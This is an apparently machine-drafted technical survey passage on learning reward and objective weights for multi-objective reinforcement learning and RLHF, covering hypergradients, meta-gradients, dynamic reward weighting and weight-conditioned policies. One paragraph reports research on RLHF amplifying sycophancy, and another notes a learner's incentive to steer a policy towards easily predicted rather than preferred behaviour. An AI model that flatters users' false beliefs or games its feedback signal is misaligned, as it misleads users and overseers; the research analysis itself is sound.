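log π_w(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + [w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y)] / β − log Z(x)

To see the effect of weight k, differentiate each term. The reference policy doesn't depend on the weights, and the bracket contributes r_k/β. As with the slope of V, a general property set out in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* makes the derivative of log Z the trained policy's average of r_k, divided by β. So

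∂ log π_w / ∂w_k = (r_k − E[r_k]) / β

where E is the average under π_w. Raising a weight makes a response more likely if it scores above the policy's current average on that reward, and less likely if it scores below.

Now let U(x, y) be the score that the outer objective gives a response, and suppose it does not depend on the weights. The derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, which yields

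∂E[U] / ∂w_k = E[U · (r_k − E[r_k])] / β = Cov(U, r_k) / β

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, so a weight should rise if responses that score well on its reward also tend to have high U. With many prompts, the outer learner computes the covariance within each prompt and averages the results across prompts, because training can change the responses but not the prompts.

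The Hessian has disappeared from the hypergradient because it cancels. When the parameters are the logarithms of the response probabilities, up to a constant, the Hessian at the optimum equals −β times a covariance matrix that also appears in both gradients. This matrix has no ordinary inverse, because adding the same constant to every parameter leaves the policy unchanged, but the hypergradient is still well defined.

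In the three-response example, suppose the outer objective gives U = 0.2 to A (full instructions with the dangerous chemical), 0.5 to B (the refusal) and 1 to C (the safe compromise). Raising w moves weight from harmlessness to helpfulness, so the slope of expected U with respect to w is the covariance of U with the helpfulness reward minus the harmlessness reward, divided by β. That difference in rewards is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. At w = 0.5 the policy gives A and B a probability of 0.31 each, so the difference averages zero and the covariance is 0.31 × 0.2 − 0.31 × 0.5 = −0.093. Dividing by β = 0.5 gives a slope of −0.19.

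| w | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Expected U | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.596 | −0.19 |
| 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.620 | −0.07 |
| 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.624 | 0.00 |
| 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.616 | 0.08 |

A gradient step of size 1 takes w from 0.50 to 0.31, and further steps approach the best weight near 0.19. Expected U rises by less than 0.03, and the best response, C, becomes less likely. No choice of w can make C much more likely when the penalty is this strong, so the outer learner gains by shifting probability from A to B, which is less bad.

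With a weaker penalty (β = 0.1), the policy can choose C more often, and the best weight moves to about 0.46. The slope at w = 0.5 is −0.64. The hypergradient is useful only while the policy still varies its answers. At β = 0.02, the slope shrinks to −0.10 because the policy chooses C almost every time, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. Without a penalty, w has no effect between 0.4 and 0.6, and outside that range the policy switches to another response.

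### What the covariance can and cannot predict

If U is r_k, the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative. Raising one weight while the others stay fixed therefore never lowers the average of its own reward. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) obtains the same mean and variance by differentiating the logarithm of Z. The guarantee doesn't hold when the weights must sum to one, because raising one weight then lowers another. If r₂ always equals 2r₁, for example, moving weight from r₂ to r₁ makes the combined reward a smaller multiple of r₁, and both averages fall.

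The formula is also local. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) derives a similar covariance law for a single KL-penalised improvement step, and observes that the covariance can change sign during training because it depends on the current policy, which keeps changing. An update may help an objective early in training and harm it later, even if the two objectives are compatible in the long run. In the example, the slope changes sign at w = 0.19.

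Equal steps in the weights also produce unequal changes in the policy. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) studies two rewards under a KL penalty and shows that the outcome moves smoothly along the Pareto front as the weight changes, but at a speed that depends on the weight. It spaces its weights by distance along the front. Because of the same unevenness, an outer learner with a fixed step size may progress slowly in one range of weights and overshoot in another.

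A similar formula holds exactly for larger changes. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that KL-penalised training changes the average of any behaviour by that behaviour's covariance with exp(R/β) under the reference policy, divided by Z. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. In their experiments, the reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses predicted the direction in which behaviour drifted, so the idealised formula has some predictive power for real language models.

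In principle, this result lets a developer evaluate any weights without training, by sampling responses from the reference policy, scoring them on every reward and on U, and reweighting them by exp(R/β). When β is small, however, a few rare, high-scoring responses make up nearly all of the reweighted sample. Shapira and colleagues note that such responses can even reverse the direction of a behavioural change as optimisation grows stronger.

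Estimating the local covariance is easier, since GRPO already samples a group of responses for each prompt, but the estimate is noisy. In the three-response example at w = 0.5, the slope estimated from a group of eight has a standard error of about 0.16, nearly as large as the slope itself. A group of 64 reduces this to 0.05, and averaging over prompts reduces it further. Each response also needs its own U, which again requires human judgement.

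### PARL

PARL applies implicit differentiation to a whole set of reward parameters ν, not just objective weights, for agents that act over many steps. Its outer objective has the form

G(ν, θ*(ν)) = E[U_ν(τ)] + Z(ν)

Here τ is a trajectory, the record of an agent's situations and actions. Z is a regulariser on the reward parameters and is unrelated to the Z(x) above. The average is over trajectories from the trained policy. For human feedback, the system samples two trajectories and a person picks the better one. U is then the log-probability that the current reward assigns to that choice under the Bradley–Terry model.

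Differentiating G gives

∇_ν G = E[U_ν(τ) · Σ_h ∇_ν log π_θ*(ν)(a_h | s_h)] + E[∇_ν U_ν(τ)] + ∇_ν Z(ν)

where a_h is the action in situation s_h. A conventional pipeline that refits its reward to a batch of comparisons follows only the last two terms. The first term carries the reward's influence on the policy, which Chakraborty and colleagues say such pipelines ignore. They also object that the averages should run over the policy that the current parameters produce, but pipelines that keep collecting fresh comparisons already come close to that.

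When U measures the fit to human choices, the extra term gives the outer learner an incentive to steer the policy towards behaviour whose comparisons are easy to predict, because doing so can raise G whether or not people prefer that behaviour.

The A-PARL algorithm runs K policy-gradient steps under the current reward and uses the resulting policy as an approximation to θ*. It then samples trajectories from this policy, estimates ∇_ν G with the implicit formula, updates the reward parameters and repeats.

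Chakraborty and colleagues appear to give an incomplete Hessian for this calculation. Their expression averages the return times the second derivative of the log-probabilities, but omits the return times a product of first derivatives, which is also part of the second derivative of an expected return. Without this term, adding a constant to every reward would change the Hessian, although it does not change which policy is best. The experiments probably did not depend on the printed expression, because they used standard software for such gradients and first-order approximations.

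In those experiments, simulated robots had to walk, open a door or press a button. A program that knew the true reward supplied the preferences, with some deliberate mistakes to imitate people. The main baseline was PEBBLE, an established method that alternates between fitting a reward and training a policy, run with and without extra unlabelled data. Averaged over five runs, A-PARL performed almost as well as an agent trained on the true reward. After half a million steps in the door task, A-PARL's robot opened the door, while PEBBLE's got stuck.

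Chakraborty and colleagues gave all the methods the same learning rates and optimiser, which makes the comparison reasonably fair. They limited the extra data for the stronger version of PEBBLE, and acknowledge that more data could improve it significantly. The saving of up to 63 per cent in samples is the best case, and because of the first-order approximations, it is unclear how much of that saving an accurate hypergradient would deliver.

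For language models with a KL penalty, learning a whole reward function doesn't need two levels. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) follows an earlier method, SAIL, in substituting the exponential formula into the outer objective, which gives a single-level problem in the policy alone. This works because every policy that gives some probability to each response is optimal for some reward. The same shortcut isn't available for learning weights on K fixed rewards, because the reachable policies form a family with at most K − 1 dimensions, and searching that family still means searching over the weights.

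### HPGD: learning from the follower's behaviour

PARL's outer learner needs access to the inner learner's parameters and derivatives. *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement with hyper policy gradient descent (HPGD). The outer learner, called the leader, may face many followers with different preferences, and outside circumstances such as the weather may affect what each follower should do.

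The follower's objective includes an entropy bonus of strength λ, so its optimal policy is again an exponential formula. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the total future reward expected after taking it. Differentiating with respect to the leader's variable x gives

dπ/dx = π · (∂A/∂x) / λ

where A is the action's advantage, its Q minus the average Q in that situation. This is the multi-step version of the covariance calculation. When a complete response counts as one action and x is weight k, ∂A/∂x is just r_k − E[r_k].

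To estimate ∂A/∂x, the leader sums the discounted derivatives of the rewards along the follower's trajectories. For objective weights, the derivative of the weighted reward with respect to w_k is r_k, so the leader only has to sum each objective's discounted rewards. If the leader can also change how the environment responds to actions, the estimate needs a further term. The follower can use any training algorithm that gets close to its optimum, but its remaining error biases the leader's gradient proportionally.

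A leader that does control the follower's training can save computation. Thoma and colleagues stop the follower at random, usually early, and give the rare long runs extra weight. The estimates then have the same average as if every run were long and take much less computation on average, but individual estimates are noisier.

Thoma and colleagues tested HPGD in a grid of four rooms, where the leader used small penalties to steer an agent through a marked cell on its way to one of two goals. In the setting they highlight, HPGD scored 0.91, compared with 0.58 for a method with exact gradients and full knowledge of the environment, and 0.59 for one that only compared outcomes at nearby settings. The two lower-scoring methods had settled for steering the agent on its way to the easier goal. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the noise in HPGD's gradients helped it escape this local optimum. Across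 all nine settings, the exact method was ahead in five, HPGD was ahead in two, and they tied in two. Sampling therefore reduces accuracy somewhat, though less than one might expect for a method that uses only observed behaviour.

In a simulated economy, HPGD set taxes for two groups of households with different tastes. It raised social welfare by about 25 per cent and learned to tax the most popular good lightly. The outcome-comparing method reached similar welfare, but more slowly and without learning to tax that good lightly.

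### A hypergradient without convexity

Implicit differentiation normally requires an inner problem that is convex, or at least has a Hessian that is safe to invert. Reinforcement learning guarantees neither, even with an entropy bonus. *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2025) avoids the Hessian by differentiating a different equation.

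The derivation starts from the value of each situation under the best policy, which depends on the immediate rewards and on the values of the situations that may follow. Each application of this relation shrinks any error by the discount factor γ, a number below 1, so exactly one set of values satisfies the relation. Differentiating it leads to the matrix I − γP, which has one row per situation and always has an inverse. Here P holds the probabilities of moving between situations under the best policy. When the environment is unknown, averages over sampled trajectories replace the inverse, and the estimate becomes the same discounted sum of reward derivatives that HPGD uses.

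Yang, Gao and Yuan tested the resulting algorithm, SoBiRL, on three Atari games and three simulated robots, using preferences in place of rewards. On the game BeamRider, it scored 8,460 on average over five runs, against 7,504 for HPGD and 6,125 for a pipeline that fits the reward and policy separately. SoBiRL beat the separate pipeline on all six tasks, but HPGD scored slightly higher than SoBiRL on Space Invaders. They describe SoBiRL as on a par with an agent trained on the true reward, which is generous because that agent scored higher on five of the six tasks.

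The reward models' accuracy on BeamRider complicates the explanation. The outer objective was to predict preferences, which the separate pipeline's model did with about 85 per cent accuracy and SoBiRL's with only about 54 per cent, barely better than guessing. Yang, Gao and Yuan argue that the indirect part of the hypergradient explores for rewards that produce a better policy. That may be so, but then the improvement in play did not come from doing well on the outer objective, and it is weak evidence that following the hypergradient improves that objective.

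The derivation also assumes a finite number of situations and a policy that can represent any distribution. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) extends it to networks that cannot represent every distribution. The paper bounds the error in the hypergradient by two gaps between the trained policy and the exponential formula: the difference in their log-probabilities, and the difference in how those log-probabilities respond to the reward parameters. The outer learner is trying to find this response, but a network can match the ideal probabilities closely at one setting of the reward parameters and still respond wrongly when they change, so the second gap is hard to keep small.

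## Can the weights be updated while the policy is still learning?

The exact hypergradient describes how a fully trained policy changes with the objective weights, so a developer who follows it must train the policy, adjust the weights a little and train again. Adjusting the weights during a single training run takes far less compute. After each policy update, the outer learner only has to calculate how the weights affected that update and whether the effect was good.

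### The one-step meta-gradient

Let g_k be the gradient of the policy's average score on reward k, which is the direction in parameter space that raises this score fastest. One policy step of size α on the weighted reward gives the new parameters

θ′ = θ + α · (w₁g₁ + … + w_K g_K)

The outer learner evaluates F at θ′. A small increase in w_k moves θ′ along g_k, by α times the increase, so the chain rule gives

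∂F(θ′)/∂w_k = α · ∇F(θ′) · g_k

The last product is an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction. A weight should therefore rise if a policy step that increases its reward also improves the outer objective. A KL penalty adds a term to the policy step, but this term doesn't contain the weights, so the formula stays the same.

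This one-step meta-gradient doesn't require a Hessian or a fully trained policy. It treats the current parameters θ as given, although they depend on earlier weights, and it leaves out everything that happens after the next step.

The three-response example shows the effect of these omissions. The outer scores are again 0.2 for A (the dangerous instructions), 0.5 for B (the refusal) and 1 for C (the safe compromise), and the policy's parameters are the logarithms of the response probabilities. For a policy fully trained at w = 0.5 with β = 0.5, the one-step slope is −0.029α and the exact slope is −0.19. Both are negative, so both methods lower w, but the one-step slope reaches zero at w ≈ 0.35 and the exact slope at 0.19. An outer learner that used the one-step formula would therefore settle on the wrong weights even with noise-free gradients.

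The two answers differ because a single step changes the log-probabilities of likely responses much more than those of unlikely ones, whereas full training lasts long enough for the unlikely ones to catch up. The error lowers expected U only slightly here, from 0.624 at the true optimum to 0.617 at w = 0.35.

Noise causes a different problem when both gradients come from the same batch of responses. A chance error in one also appears in the other, and the inner product counts the shared error as agreement. The usual precaution is to compute the two gradients on separate data. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which learns a coefficient for agents trained on recorded behaviour, takes the policy step on one minibatch and scores the result on another.

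### Earlier uses in reinforcement learning

The method comes from work on game-playing agents and simulated robots. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) adjusted the discount factor, which sets how much an agent values later rewards, while the agent was learning to play Atari games. They updated the policy on one stretch of play and evaluated it on another, using a fixed reference discount so that the outer learner could not improve its score by changing how the score was calculated.

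They also derived the effect of all earlier steps. Each policy step adds a new direct effect of the discount factor and carries forward the old effects, which the curvature of the objective has altered in the meantime. Computing this curvature term is expensive, so they replaced it with a running total:

z′ = μz + (direct effect of the latest step)

The number μ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly old effects fade. At μ = 0, only the latest step counts, which gives the one-step meta-gradient. The Atari experiments used this setting.

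Learning the discount factor raised the median score across 57 games from 144 to 233 per cent of human level, when games started from positions in human play. The gain partly reflects a poor starting value. When Xu, van Hasselt and Silver changed the baseline's discount factor by hand from 0.99 to 0.995, it scored 212 per cent, and learning the factor with 0.995 as the reference raised this to 268 per cent. Without the current discount factor as an input, the agent scored only 183 per cent, well below the hand-tuned baseline, probably because its value estimates still reflected old settings.

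*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) applied the same chain rule to a whole reward function. Its system, LIRPG, trains the policy on the task's own reward plus a learned "intrinsic" reward. LIRPG updates the network that produces the intrinsic reward based only on how much task reward the policy earns after its next update. Instead of collecting new data to measure this, it reuses the same episode and corrects for the change in the policy. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver warn that this reuse may cause problems in random environments, where the errors in the two updates become correlated.

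LIRPG beat the standard agent on all 15 Atari games tested, by more than ten per cent on nine of them. This comparison favours LIRPG because Zheng and colleagues searched over two settings for each game and plotted the best results, while the standard agent kept its default settings. Their robot experiments are more convincing because they used the same settings for every task. With rewards delayed by 20 time steps, LIRPG improved learning in four tasks and made it worse in the fifth.

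A learned reward of this kind can't help an agent that never succeeds. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) points out that when task rewards are extremely sparse, LIRPG may receive no signal to update its intrinsic reward with. To address this, Devidze adds bonuses for exploring unfamiliar situations. Objective weights would also have no signal to update from if every sampled response failed the outer test.

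The closest ancestor of learned objective weights is BiPaRS, which Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, designed for agents with a true reward and an additional hint from the developer, called a shaping reward. The inner learner trains on

true reward + z(s, a) · shaping reward

where z is a learned weight for each situation s and action a. The outer learner adjusts z to increase the true reward alone. Hu and colleagues tried three routes to the gradient: giving the weights to the policy as an input, using the one-step meta-gradient, and an incremental version that carries forward the effects of earlier steps.

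One experiment used a pole-balancing task with a maximum of 200 steps and a harmful shaping reward that penalised the agent for straightening the pole. Simply adding this reward to the true reward kept performance low throughout training. The one-step and incremental methods learned negative weights, which rewarded the agent for straightening the pole, and balanced it for about 180 steps. Objective weights are non-negative, so they can't reverse a harmful reward and can at most remove its effect with a weight of zero.

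Hu and colleagues also found that the policy learned faster with a single weight for all situations than with their full method when the shaping reward was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere. Separate weights were better only when the reward was helpful for a pole leaning one way and harmful for a pole leaning the other way. More flexible weights are therefore worthwhile only if the right balance varies between situations.

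Researchers have since moved from learning single coefficients to learning entire update rules. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), one such rule, DiscoRL, matches or surpasses human-designed objectives on Atari and two other sets of games.

### Short-horizon bias

Looking only one step ahead favours changes with immediate benefits. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied this effect in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

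The first test problem was a simple bowl-shaped loss with 1,000 dimensions, steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Noise in the gradients makes the parameters jitter, which raises the loss most in the steep directions. Cutting the learning rate reduces the jitter and lowers the loss immediately, but it also slows progress along the flat directions, where most of the long-term improvement lies. A learner that optimises the loss only one step ahead therefore cuts the rate far too early.

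After 250 steps, the greedy schedule, chosen one step at a time, had an expected loss of 63.86. This was worse than the 42.19 reached with the best fixed settings and the 4.25 reached by a schedule optimised for the whole run. The bias requires both noise and uneven curvature. When Wu and colleagues removed the noise, the greedy schedule matched the optimised one, and they proved that it is also optimal when the curvature and noise are the same in every direction.

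A moderately longer horizon did not solve the problem. They compared two schedules on a small network that classified handwritten digits, one tuned to do well after 100 steps and the other after 20,000. At step 20,000, the 100-step schedule's training loss was more than a thousand times higher, although the gap in classification errors was smaller. They suggest that large batches, which reduce noise, and optimisers that even out the curvature might make short horizons safe.

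These experiments concern learning rates and momentum, so they apply to objective weights only by analogy. Weights that sum to one can't shrink every step the way a learning rate can, but they can still shift training towards rewards with small or steady gradients, which would have a similar effect.

A more direct danger is an objective whose benefit comes late. Suppose that teaching a model to write out its reasoning lowers the outer score by 0.01 at first, because the early attempts are clumsy, but raises it by 0.5 after a hundred steps. The one-step meta-gradient is negative at the start, so the outer learner reduces this objective's weight, and the policy may never reach the point where the reasoning helps. An objective that helps quickly and then saturates does less harm, because its gradient shrinks once the policy has learned it, and the weight can move to other objectives.

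### Dynamic reward weighting

Lu and colleagues apply the one-step idea to language models. Let J_k be the policy's average score on reward k. In their version of the bi-level problem, the inner learner maximises w₁J₁ + … + w_K J_K, and the outer objective is the unweighted sum J₁ + … + J_K at the trained parameters θ*(w). Since nobody can compute θ*(w) at every step, they replace it with the parameters after the next policy update. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope there, predicts the change in each score:

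J_i(θ′) ≈ J_i(θ) + η · ∇J_i · (w₁∇J₁ + … + w_K∇J_K)

Here η is the learning rate. Adding up the K predictions and collecting the terms that contain each weight gives a total improvement of η(w₁I₁ + … + w_K I_K), where

I_k = ∇J_k · (∇J₁ + … + ∇J_K)

I_k is the influence score of objective k. It combines the squared length of the objective's gradient with the inner products between that gradient and all the others. An objective scores highly if the policy still has a lot to learn about it, or if learning it also helps the rest.

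Apart from the step size, I_k matches the one-step meta-gradient for an outer objective that counts every reward equally, except that the outer gradient is computed at the old parameters θ instead of the new ones. Devidze makes the same simplification when deriving updates for learned rewards, under the stated assumption that the gradient changes little over a single policy step.

The predicted improvement is a straight-line function of the weights, so maximising it would put all the weight on the objective with the highest score. Lu and colleagues prevent this by charging the outer learner for moving away from its previous weights. The charge is μ times the KL divergence between the new and old weights (this μ is unrelated to the fading factor above). The best weights under this charge are

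new w_k = w_k · exp(ηI_k/μ) / (the sum of the same expression over all objectives)

The exponential keeps every weight positive, and the division makes them sum to one. The penalty on changing the weights is better understood as a way to slow those changes than as an estimate of the terms left out of the Taylor expansion, which is how the derivation presents it. The omitted terms depend on how the rewards curve, not on the previous weights. A small μ allows large jumps, while a large μ keeps the weights almost fixed.

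Suppose two objectives have gradients (3, 0) and (1, 1), and the weights start equal. The gradients sum to (4, 1). The first objective scores 3 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 12, and the second scores 1 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 5. With η/μ = 0.1, the exponentials are 3.32 and 1.65, so the weights move to 0.67 and 0.33. If the gradients stay the same, the next update moves them to 0.80 and 0.20.

Suppose the developer doubles the scale of the first reward, for example by awarding two points for a correct answer instead of one. The gradients become (6, 0) and (1, 1), the scores become 42 and 8, and a single update moves the weights to 0.97 and 0.03. Doubling a reward already doubles its effect on the policy, so keeping the balance unchanged would require a smaller weight, but this method gives it a larger one because the reward's scale enters the score twice, through the objective's own gradient and through the outer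 sum. As with worst-case weights, the rewards therefore need comparable scales. Lu and colleagues use rewards of 0 or 1 throughout, which helps, though rewards on the same scale can still have gradients of very different lengths.

Noise also distorts the scores, because the algorithm estimates all the gradients from one batch and random error inflates each estimate's squared length. If the estimate of (1, 1) contains independent random errors with an average squared length of 10, its expected score rises from 5 to 15 and overtakes the first objective's 12. The outer learner would then favour the second objective because its gradient estimate is noisy. Multiplying gradients from two separate batches would remove this bias.

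The fixed outer sum keeps the weights from drifting until one objective has all the weight. In the three-response example, the two influence scores are equal at w = 0.5. For a policy trained at w = 0.6, harmlessness has the higher score, so the update moves w back towards 0.5.

### What the theorem bounds

Lu and colleagues prove that no weight can grow without limit relative to another. Repeating the update T times multiplies the ratio of two weights by

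exp(sum over t of τ_t · (I_i − I_j))

where τ_t is the value of η/μ at step t and the scores are those at that step. They assume that no objective's gradient is longer than some constant C, which means that two scores can't differ by more than 2KC². They also assume that the step sizes τ_t add up to a finite total ℓ, however long training continues. The ratio can then never exceed its starting value times exp(2KC²ℓ).

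This bound can be very large. In the example with gradients (3, 0) and (1, 1), K = 2 and C = 3, so 2KC² = 36. If the step sizes add up to 1, the theorem allows one weight to be about 4 × 10¹⁵ times the other. If the gradients stayed the same, the actual ratio would be about 1,100, which leaves the second objective with less than a thousandth of the weight.

The theorem also does not show that the weights are good. The proof requires only that the scores be bounded, so it would work equally well for random scores, or for scores with their signs reversed, which would favour the least useful objectives. Any convergence is explained by the assumption that the step sizes have a finite total, which brings the weights to rest wherever they happen to be. It is therefore not evidence for Lu and colleagues' comment that the weights "ultimately converge to a valid multi-objective equilibrium". The theorem's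 practical advice is only to start with equal weights and let the learning rate decay.

### The hypervolume variant

Lu and colleagues offer a second method for developers who already know their priorities, which keeps the weights fixed and scales the whole reward. It records the best trade-offs found so far and measures them by hypervolume, the volume of the region of outcomes that at least one of these trade-offs matches or beats, bounded below by a fixed reference point.

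With two objectives, hypervolume is an area. Suppose the only recorded checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) scores (0.6, 0.6) and the reference point is (0, 0), so the area is 0.36. A new checkpoint that scores (0.7, 0.5) adds a strip 0.1 wide and 0.5 high, with an area of 0.05. One that scores (0.5, 0.5) adds nothing. After each step, the method multiplies all rewards in the next batch by

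0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(added hypervolume)

where tanh is a function that levels off at 1. The multiplier is 0.5 when a checkpoint adds nothing, about 0.57 for the strip of 0.05, and never more than 2. The minimum of 0.5 is there because rewards of zero led to longer and worse responses.

Multiplying every reward by the same number changes how strongly the policy responds to all the objectives, but not the balance between them. Standard GRPO removes even this effect, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels any common factor. If Lu and colleagues used this form, their GRPO runs with and without the multiplier differed only by chance. With the multiplier, the accuracy-focused run rose from 83.2 to 85.0 per cent accuracy, and its average response shortened from 701 to 619 tokens. The efficiency-focused run gained 0.3 points of accuracy, but its average response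 lengthened from 650 to 731 tokens. In that case, these gaps give a rough idea of how much two runs of the same method can differ.

The multiplier can have an effect under REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, if the implementation doesn't rescale the rewards. With REINFORCE, it improved all three measures for two of the three sets of weights. With the third set, equal weights, accuracy and clarity fell slightly, although this setting produced the largest multipliers. Lu and colleagues suggest that the updates had become too aggressive.

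### How well did the learned weights work?

In the main experiments, which used Qwen3-8B and the Math500 problems, Lu and colleagues scored each of the three objectives with a simple rule. The accuracy score was based on whether the final answer was correct, and the conciseness score on how the response's length compared with the average of earlier responses. The clarity score was based on explicit reasoning steps marked by words such as "first" and "second", so it measures the form of an explanation more than its quality.

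The gradient-based method assumes that the gradient of the weighted reward equals the weighted sum of the separate rewards' gradients. To keep this true, Lu and colleagues left the KL penalty out of the rewards and effectively disabled clipping by setting its limits to 100. They report that disabling clipping also improved the results. GRPO's division by the standard deviation still breaks the equality, because the divisor depends on the weights. To save computation, they calculated the influence scores from only layers 10 to 25, reasoning that middle layers hold the most general knowledge. The scores therefore do not reflect any agreement or conflict in the other layers.

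They tested the method with GRPO, REINFORCE and RLOO, which scores each response against the average of the others in its group. The table compares the learned weights with equal fixed weights under two training setups. "Same settings" means the decaying learning rate and disabled clipping used for the learned weights. "Ordinary settings" means the constant learning rate and normal clipping of the baseline in the hypervolume experiments. Each figure averages the checkpoints on that run's Pareto front.

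| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Learned | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| GRPO | Equal, same settings | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| GRPO | Equal, ordinary settings | 0.832 | 687 | 0.935 |
| REINFORCE | Learned | 0.802 | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| REINFORCE | Equal, same settings | 0.760 | 1,336 | 0.850 |
| REINFORCE | Equal, ordinary settings | 0.798 | 872 | 0.994 |
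| RLOO | Learned | 0.820 | 701 | 0.980 |
| RLOO | Equal, same settings | 0.820 | 847 | 0.937 |
| RLOO | Equal, ordinary settings | 0.820 | 720 | 0.940 |

Learned weights did better than fixed weights under the same settings, but most of this advantage disappears when the fixed weights are run under ordinary settings. Under the same settings, learned weights shortened responses by about a quarter with GRPO without losing accuracy, and raised accuracy by more than four points with REINFORCE. Under ordinary settings, the efficiency-focused GRPO run, which gave accuracy a fixed weight of 0.25, reached 0.837 accuracy, 650 tokens and 0.970 clarity, almost exactly the result of the learned weights. With REINFORCE, equal weights under ordinary settings came within half a point of the learned weights' accuracy, used far fewer tokens and scored higher on clarity.

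The special settings seem to have made the fixed weights perform worse, and the learned weights may have mainly recovered that lost performance. The comparison across settings isn't perfectly fair either, because Lu and colleagues ran the ordinary REINFORCE baselines three times and reported the run that converged fastest.

Lu and colleagues also compared the method with PAMA, which chooses weights that make the combined gradient as small as possible. PAMA reached only 36 per cent accuracy with GRPO, and its responses averaged 1,934 tokens, close to the limit of 2,048. PAMA's code was not public, so they wrote their own version, and the poor result may reflect a fault in that version or its settings.

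During training, the weight on conciseness fell quickly from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. Lu and colleagues attribute this to conciseness being easy to learn, while accuracy needs continued effort. The influence score suggests another reason. When they trained a separate model on each objective, the accuracy and clarity models stayed similar while the conciseness model diverged from both. Accuracy and clarity therefore probably raise each other's scores, and conciseness gets little help from either. A simple form of short-horizon bias would have favoured conciseness, the quickest objective to learn, so this run shows no sign of it.

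Training with this method took 24 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 14 for the hypervolume variant, which needs no separate gradient for each objective. With GRPO, the learned weights reached their Pareto front after 63 steps on average and the fixed weights after 72, but this saving was too small to offset the slower steps. *SAW* (2026) raises the same objection to methods that derive weights from the objectives' gradients, since they need several extra passes through the network at every step. It instead weights each reward according to how informative it currently is.

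Further tests used the same constant learning rate with learned and fixed weights, which removes one difference between the settings. These tests covered algebra problems, writing secure database code, and models from three other families. In the plotted results, the learned weights gave better trade-offs than the fixed ones, though clarity soon reached its ceiling for two of the models.

The gains were limited for two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose answers became less accurate whenever they became shorter. Lu and colleagues suspect that the models were too small, or that their earlier training had left too little room for improvement. The update rule also changes the weights very little in such cases. For example, if the two gradients are (3, 0) and (−3, 1), they sum to (0, 1), and the influence scores are 0 and 1. With η/μ = 0.1, equal weights move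 only to 0.48 and 0.52, so the method behaves almost as if the weights were fixed.

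## What if the policy reads the weights as an input?

A weight-conditioned policy, written π(y | x, w), takes the objective weights as an input alongside the prompt. Users can then change the balance of objectives after training, whereas updating the weights during training still produces one policy with one balance. An outer learner can also measure the effect of new weights without another training run.

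Ideally, a policy that reads the weights as an input would remove the need to trace their effect through training. If one set of parameters gave the exponential formula's policy π_w for every w, changing the input would change the policy exactly as retraining does. A real policy approximates this only near the weights it was trained on.

### One model for many balances

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced *Rewards-in-Context* (RiC), which puts target scores in the prompt instead of weights. They scored every response in a dataset with the reward models, added the scores to the corresponding prompt and fine-tuned Llama-2 7B to reproduce the response. In a second stage, the model answered 20,000 prompts with ambitious targets. Yang and colleagues discarded the answers that fell below the 70th percentile on every reward and trained the model on the rest, mixed with filtered original data.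 At test time, a rule converts a user's weights into targets. With two rewards, the target is the maximum score for any reward with a weight of 0.5 or more, and proportionally lower for a reward with a smaller weight.

RiC gave better trade-offs than policies trained separately with fixed weights, and took 153 GPU hours, compared with 1,477 for five such policies. It also beat Rewarded Soups, which trains one policy per reward and averages their parameters in proportion to the user's weights. However, when *Which Preferences to Train On?* rescored each method's answers with reward models not used in training, RiC's scores fell sharply, probably because it had fitted the quirks of its own reward models.

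*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the weights themselves in the prompt and trains with PPO, so the policy can improve on its data instead of only imitating it. Its system, MOC, also penalises the policy when its average rewards differ too much from the weights. In a small game about a fisherman who can fish or gather wood, agents trained on a weighted reward favoured one activity, while MOC's agent earned the two rewards in roughly the requested proportions. However, the gradient of this penalty pushes a reward down whenever it exceeds its weight. If a user gives harmlessness a weight of 0.2, the penalty discourages harmlessness scores above 0.2, even when a higher score wouldn't reduce any other reward.

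The weights that appear in training also matter. *Which Preferences to Train On?* compares three fixed distributions of random weights. The distribution concentrated on balanced weights worked best when the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst when they were humour and helpfulness. The paper's own method shifts the distribution during training towards weights that currently earn the lowest weighted reward, and it matched or beat all three on both pairs of objectives. However, because V is convex, balanced weights on conflicting objectives earn a low weighted reward even under the best policy, so a low reward isn't always a sign of poor training.

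Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, choose the training weights for each prompt. Their system, PRO, starts with answers that people preferred, scores them on every reward and converts the scores into weights:

w̃_k = exp(r_k / τ) / (the sum of the same expression over all rewards)

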